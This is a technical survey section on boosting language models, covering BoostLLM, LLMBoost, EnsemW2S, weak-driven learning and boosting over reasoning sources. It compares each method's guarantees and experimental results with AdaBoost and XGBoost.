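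## Training language models in a boosted sequence

When a language model classifies the rows of a table instead of writing free text, boosting uses the same labels, error measure and vote as AdaBoost. Some of the earliest attempts to boost language models did this.

### Summaries as weak classifiers

Manikandan, Jiang and Kolter (2023), in *Language models are weak learners*, boosted GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, without changing any of its parameters. GPT-3 first turned each row of a table into a short description, with words such as "low" and "high" in place of numbers. Each round of boosting then had four steps:

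1. Draw a sample of rows that fits into one prompt, favouring rows with large AdaBoost weights.
2. Ask GPT-3 to summarise what distinguishes the labels in the sample.
3. Put the summary into a prompt, have GPT-3 classify all the training rows with it, and compute the weighted error.
4. If the error is no better than random guessing, go back to step 1. Otherwise, give the summary a vote and raise the weights of the rows it got wrong.

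The final classifier is a weighted vote among the summaries.

Step 4 checks the weak-learning condition in every round. This condition is the right one for the 13 data sets with two labels, but the other five have three to six, and accuracy just above chance may not be enough for boosting when there are more than two. The check also covers only the training rows. One data set had 40, and a summary that predicted labels at random would beat chance on 40 equally weighted rows 44% of the time. Since the program keeps drawing summaries until one passes, even a useless learner would soon pass the check.

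The results on new rows are therefore better evidence. Boosting had a lower test error than a single summary picked from about 25 on 17 of the 18 data sets, and tied on the other. It beat XGBoost on only six, all with 306 rows or fewer. On a table of 73 healthy and ill hamsters, boosting had an error of 21% and XGBoost 41%. On a table of wines with 13 numerical measurements, boosting had an error of 32% and XGBoost 4%. Part of the advantage on small tables probably comes from what GPT-3 had learned about the subject in pretraining, since its predictions from a few examples got worse when Manikandan and colleagues hid the column names.

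### Adapters that fit the remaining error

*BoostLLM* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also classifies tables, but it trains the model, using an approach like gradient boosting. It trains five adapters in turn on the same pretrained model. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters attached to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. Each adapter scores every label, and BoostLLM multiplies those scores by 0.3 and adds them to the total from earlier rounds. Training changes only the newest adapter, and the classification part of the loss measures the error of the total.

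BoostLLM doesn't reweight rows explicitly, but a row that the total already classifies correctly and confidently has little influence on the next adapter, because the slope of that part of the loss is near zero for that row. In the full version, the adapter receives a second description of each row, which includes rules from an XGBoost model, such as "age over 30 and income at most 50,000".

The table gives results for training on 128 labelled rows, averaged over nine data sets. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks items that have a label above items that don't, and 100 is perfect.

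| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| One adapter | 74.8 |
| Five adapters trained independently and averaged | 76.1 |
| XGBoost | 78.5 |
| Five adapters trained in sequence | 78.8 |
| Five adapters trained in sequence, with XGBoost's rules | 79.7 |

The two five-adapter ensembles without XGBoost's rules have the same number of parameters, so comparing them shows how much boosting adds beyond averaging. Averaging five adapters raises the score by 1.3 points over a single adapter, and training them in sequence adds another 2.7.

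Wang and colleagues also divided a fixed total of 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, into different numbers of rounds. One round of 30 epochs scored 74.6, and two rounds of 15 scored 76.9. Runs with three to 15 rounds scored between 78.7 and 79.9, while 30 rounds of one epoch each scored 77.9.

In long sequences, the running total of scores also keeps growing until the ensemble is so confident that later adapters can hardly correct it. With 30 rounds and rules from a larger XGBoost model, BoostLLM scored 79.1. Shrinking the running total by a tenth before each addition raised this to 80.3, but lowered the standard five-round version's score to 78.1.

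No theorem supports BoostLLM, and it has no step that rejects an adapter without an edge. The evidence for an edge is that average precision rose from round to round. BoostLLM beats XGBoost only when there is little training data. With all the training rows, XGBoost and BoostLLM with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both scored 83.0. The baselines did not include tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are now the stronger competitors.

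### Adding corrections to next-token scores

*LLMBoost* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2025), an unrelated system with a similar name, applies boosting to written answers by chaining together two or three whole models. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. The second model reads the same question as the first and, at regular intervals in its stack, adds the first model's hidden state to its own. This lets it use the first model's intermediate work as well as its output.

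The first model gets ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). The second model's loss has an extra term wherever the first model's most likely token was wrong. This term rewards the second model for giving the right token a higher probability than that wrong one. It therefore emphasizes individual positions in the text and leaves the weights of whole examples unchanged.

LLMBoost combines the models by adding their scores. A language model gives every token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(score). LLMBoost keeps the second model's *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, then multiplies the results by a weight λ and adds them to the first model's scores.

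Suppose the next token should be the answer to 17 × 6, there are three candidates, and *k* is 2.

| Candidate | First model's score | Second model's score | Total with λ = 0.3 | Total with λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 112 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 96 | 0.0 | 0.5, set to 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Probability of 102 | 24% | 82% | 38% | 53% |

A vote between the two models would be a tie. Adding the scores also accounts for how much higher each model scores its own answer than the other one, and with λ = 0.6 the correct answer has the higher total.

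#### What the error guarantee assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that adding a model reduces the expected squared error of the probabilities, provided that λ is small enough and the new model's corrections are good enough. Let *u* be the remaining error in one token's probability and *c* the change that the new model would make to it at full weight. For a small λ, the new squared error is about

(*u* − λ*c*)² = *u*² − 2λ*uc* + λ²*c*².

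If *uc* is positive on average, the middle term outweighs the last one when λ is small, and the error falls.

The average of *uc* is positive if the new model's average correction, applied in full, would leave less squared error than no correction. This must hold at every position and for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues designed the training to encourage this, but their theorem assumes it. The theorem therefore shows only that a correction that is useful when applied in full is also useful at a small weight.

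AdaBoost's guarantee is stronger because a fixed edge shrinks the error bound by a fixed factor every round. LLMBoost's theorem sets no minimum improvement, so the error could level off far above zero. A lower squared error also may not change the answer. In the example, setting λ to 0.3 reduces the squared error, summed over the three candidates, from 1.02 to 0.71, but 112 is still the most likely token.

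#### Results

The table shows average accuracy on four tests of arithmetic and six of common sense.

| Base model and tests | One model | Vote of three | LLMBoost, two models | LLMBoost, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 68.2% | 69.7% | 71.5% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 77.5% | 79.4% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, common sense | 80.0% | 83.1% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
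| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense | 82.3% | 82.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |

Two chained models beat a vote of three in every row of the table. Across all base models, including two smaller ones, the second model in the chain added 2.7 to 4.5 points and the third added another 0.1 to 1.3.

### Reweighting tokens to train a stronger model

Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker model's answers as labels for training a stronger one. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as an analogy for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

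*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single weak supervisor with a boosted sequence of up to five. The method follows AdaBoost closely but weights every token of every training answer. In each round, it draws tokens according to their weights and trains a new copy of the weak model to predict only those tokens, with the rest of the answer as context. To label a new question, it writes an answer one token at a time, averaging the models' next-token probabilities according to their vote weights.

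If *e* is a member's weighted error and *p* is the error of the pretrained model before any of this training, the member's vote weight is

*a* = ln((1 − *e*)/*e*) + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose *p* is 40% and *e* is 30%. Then *a* is 0.44, and the program multiplies the weight of each wrong token by exp(0.44), or 1.56. After rescaling, the wrong tokens hold exactly 40% of the weight. AdaBoost resets the latest member's error to 50% in every round, whereas EnsemW2S resets it to the pretrained model's error.

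EnsemW2S checks its version of the weak-learning condition in each round and stops if *e* is not below *p*. This condition requires each member to beat the pretrained model, which is different from beating chance. If the pretrained model gets 70% of tokens wrong, a member that gets 60% wrong meets the condition, but a vote among such members may never reach high accuracy.

Agrawal and colleagues also give a proof that the training error falls exponentially, but it contains a mistake. The proof bounds the error by the product of the totals used to rescale the weights, and it requires each total to be below 1. Since the update raises the weights of wrong tokens and leaves the others unchanged, each total is above 1. In the example, the total is 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.56, or 1.17.

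AdaBoost's proof can fix the claim when *p* is below 50%. Multiplying the wrong tokens' weights by √1.56 and dividing the right ones' by √1.56 gives the same weights after rescaling, and the total before rescaling is 0.94. But after five rounds the bound is still 72%, far above the first member's 30% error. The proof also covers only a vote on each token after the correct preceding text, while the real system averages probabilities and continues its own text.

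The gains were modest but consistent. On QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, a single supervisor with 3 billion parameters scored 81.3% and the boosted sequence scored 85.2%. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 85.0% when trained on the single supervisor's labels, 88.1% when trained on the sequence's labels, and 88.8% when trained on the true labels. On similar tests in science and mathematics, using the sequence's labels instead of the single supervisor's raised the student's accuracy by about two percentage points. When five members were given equal weights, the score on QuaRTz was only 76.0%.

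### Training against an earlier version

Some of the researchers behind LLMBoost also wrote *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their method starts with a pretrained model and a fine-tuned version of it. It selects training examples where the fine-tuned model is uncertain or where fine-tuning has changed the uncertainty. It then mixes the two models' next-token scores, trains both so that the mixture predicts the correct token, and keeps only the stronger model.

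The weak model helps by making training harder. The next-token loss lowers each wrong token's score in proportion to the token's probability, so a strong model learns little more about a wrong token to which it already assigns a low probability. Suppose the strong model gives three tokens scores of 5, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. The second token has a probability of 1.8%. If the weak model's scores are 1, 1 and 0, averaging the two models' scores gives 3, 1 and 0, and the second token's probability rises to 11.4%. The strong model contributes half of the average, so its score for that token receives half of the downward push, or 5.7%, about three times as much as before.

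This method concentrates on hard examples, as boosting does, but it is not boosting. It identifies those examples by uncertainty instead of mistakes, and it discards the combination at the end. Boosting's guarantees apply to the combined predictor, not to a single member. Gradient boosting also keeps the earlier predictors fixed while the new one corrects them, whereas here both models change.

The method still seems useful as a way to fine-tune a single model. When every method trained for two epochs, Qwen3-4B averaged 69.1% accuracy on seven mathematics tests with this method, 64.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 66.6% with the best rival method. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 72.8%, 66.9% and 70.8%. These results come from single runs, and the methods did not use equal computation, because each step of this one updates two models.

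### Boosting over several sources of reasoning

A reasoning trace is the written working between a question and its answer. Collections of traces often mix sources with different styles, such as textbooks, online forums and the output of other models. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) prove that this mixing can make an easy learning problem hard, and that boosting can get around this difficulty.

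One hardness result concerns questions with yes-or-no answers and sources whose traces are always correct but use different intermediate steps. It assumes that a program can efficiently fit the traces of any one source. For a simple class of next-token rules, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can learn from the pooled traces of just two sources if each source covers different questions and the division between them is hard to learn. This holds even when every trace is labeled with its source. The program can still fit one predictor per source and write a candidate with each, and one of the candidates will nearly always be a valid trace, but it has no efficient way to tell which one is right.

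The boosting method requires a large set of questions with final answers but only a few traces from each source:

1. Give all the questions equal weight.
2. Draw a small batch of questions according to the weights, and request traces for the whole batch from one source.
3. Fit a predictor to these traces.
4. Test it on all the questions, raise the weights of those it gets wrong, and return to step 2 with the same source or a different one.
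5. After the last round, take a weighted vote on the final answer.

The batch has to be large enough, relative to the VC dimension of the possible predictors, that any predictor that fits it will probably be wrong on at most a quarter of the current weight, which is an edge of 0.25. By AdaBoost's bound, 56 successful rounds are then enough to fit 1,000 questions, and 111 are enough to fit a million. The theorem allows for somewhat more rounds because some batches fail.

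The batch size doesn't depend on the target accuracy. With one source and no boosting, halving the target error roughly doubles the number of traces needed from that source. With boosting, halving the error requires a few more rounds and more questions with final answers, which are cheaper than traces.

Here the weak-learning condition provably follows from the assumption that fitting one source is easy. The predictors can use different sources because each one only has to do well under the current example weights, and their styles of reasoning don't have to match because the vote compares only final answers. However, the learner must be able to see earlier results before choosing which questions get traces. The theorem also concerns idealised learners, and following it literally would mean training dozens of separate models.

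### What a few rounds can achieve

Boosting dozens of decision stumps takes little compute, but a boosted sequence of language models usually has only two to five members, which is too few for AdaBoost's guarantee to be of much use. If every member has a weighted error of 30%, the bound on the training error is still 65% after five rounds, and classifying 1,000 training examples correctly can take up to 80 rounds. The gains reported for these systems are therefore experimental findings that the theory doesn't predict.

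Running the ensemble also takes a lot of computation. Every EnsemW2S supervisor processes every token, and the full version of BoostLLM processes each row ten times, using two descriptions for each of five adapters. LLMBoost saves time by letting the second model start on a token before the first has finished with it. On two processors, a pair of models with 7 billion parameters each took 0.075 seconds per token, compared with 0.056 for one such model, but the pair still needed memory for both. EnsemW2S trains a single student on the ensemble's labels, so its users don't have to run the ensemble.

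#### Long texts

Even a small error rate per token can make long answers unreliable. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and one wrong token ruins an answer, a 20-token answer is right 82% of the time and a 500-token answer 0.7% of the time. Halving the error rate per token raises these figures only to 90% and 8%.

Boosting on correct text may not even halve the errors an ensemble makes when it continues its own text. EnsemW2S measures each member's mistakes after correct preceding tokens, but in use the preceding tokens can include the ensemble's own mistakes, and no training weight covers those situations. LLMBoost's theorem compares the ensembles with and without the new model after the same preceding text, so it doesn't apply once their answers diverge. Training later members on text that earlier members wrote would address this, but someone would have to supply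 the right continuation after each mistake.

Counting wrong tokens also penalises harmless differences. A member that writes "large" where the training answer has "big" is marked wrong, and reweighting makes the next member focus on that error. Later members may end up focusing on arbitrary choices of wording, much as AdaBoost can focus on mislabelled examples. Most of the tests described here avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions or short numerical answers.

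#### Members that share a pretrained model

The members of these ensembles usually start as copies of one pretrained model, so they all lack whatever it failed to learn. A new member can still improve on the training examples by memorising their answers, but this doesn't help with new questions. BoostLLM limits memorisation by training each adapter for only six epochs. The small gain from LLMBoost's third model suggests that additional models soon become less useful. Manikandan and colleagues likewise expect that on larger tables, new summaries may stop reducing the weighted error after some rounds.

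Information from outside the shared model can restore some of the edge. For example, XGBoost's rules added 0.9 points to the score of BoostLLM's boosted adapters. Mixing different language models is harder, because their scores can be added only if the models use the same token vocabulary. LLMBoost could combine Llama-3.1-8B with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which raised the larger model's accuracy from 80.0% to 83.7% on common sense and from 68.2% to 69.1% on arithmetic. Combining the larger model with a second copy of itself worked better on both.

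#### One larger or longer-trained model

The table compares boosted sequences with single models that had more parameters or more training per adapter. The scores are average precision for BoostLLM and accuracy for the others.

| Boosted sequence | Score | Single model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoostLLM, five adapters, six epochs each | 79.7 | One adapter, 30 epochs | 74.6 |
| LLMBoost, two 7-billion models, arithmetic | 80.2 | One 14-billion model | 80.1 |
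| LLMBoost, two 7-billion models, common sense | 85.6 | One 14-billion model | 85.1 |
| EnsemW2S, up to five 3-billion models, three tests | 68.7 | One 7-billion model, same labels | 67.5 |

Longer training couldn't replace boosting on BoostLLM's 128 training rows, where extra epochs mostly increase the risk of overfitting. A larger language model didn't help either, since one adapter on a model with 8 billion parameters scored 73.0. But an XGBoost model with up to 2,000 trees scored 79.5, almost as high as BoostLLM, using a tiny fraction of the compute.

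For written answers, LLMBoost's boosted pair beat one larger model by 0.1 and 0.5 points, leads too small to mean much, but it took about a quarter less time per token. EnsemW2S has a clearer lead, but its ensemble can have about twice as many parameters in total as the single model.

Boosting therefore makes most sense when labels are scarce or no larger model is available. None of the members in these experiments had more than 13 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026, which make fewer errors for a second member to correct. LLMBoost also compares its written answers mainly with those from a plain vote. A judge that picks the best of several candidates would be a more demanding comparison, because it needs no retraining and often beats a vote in mathematics.
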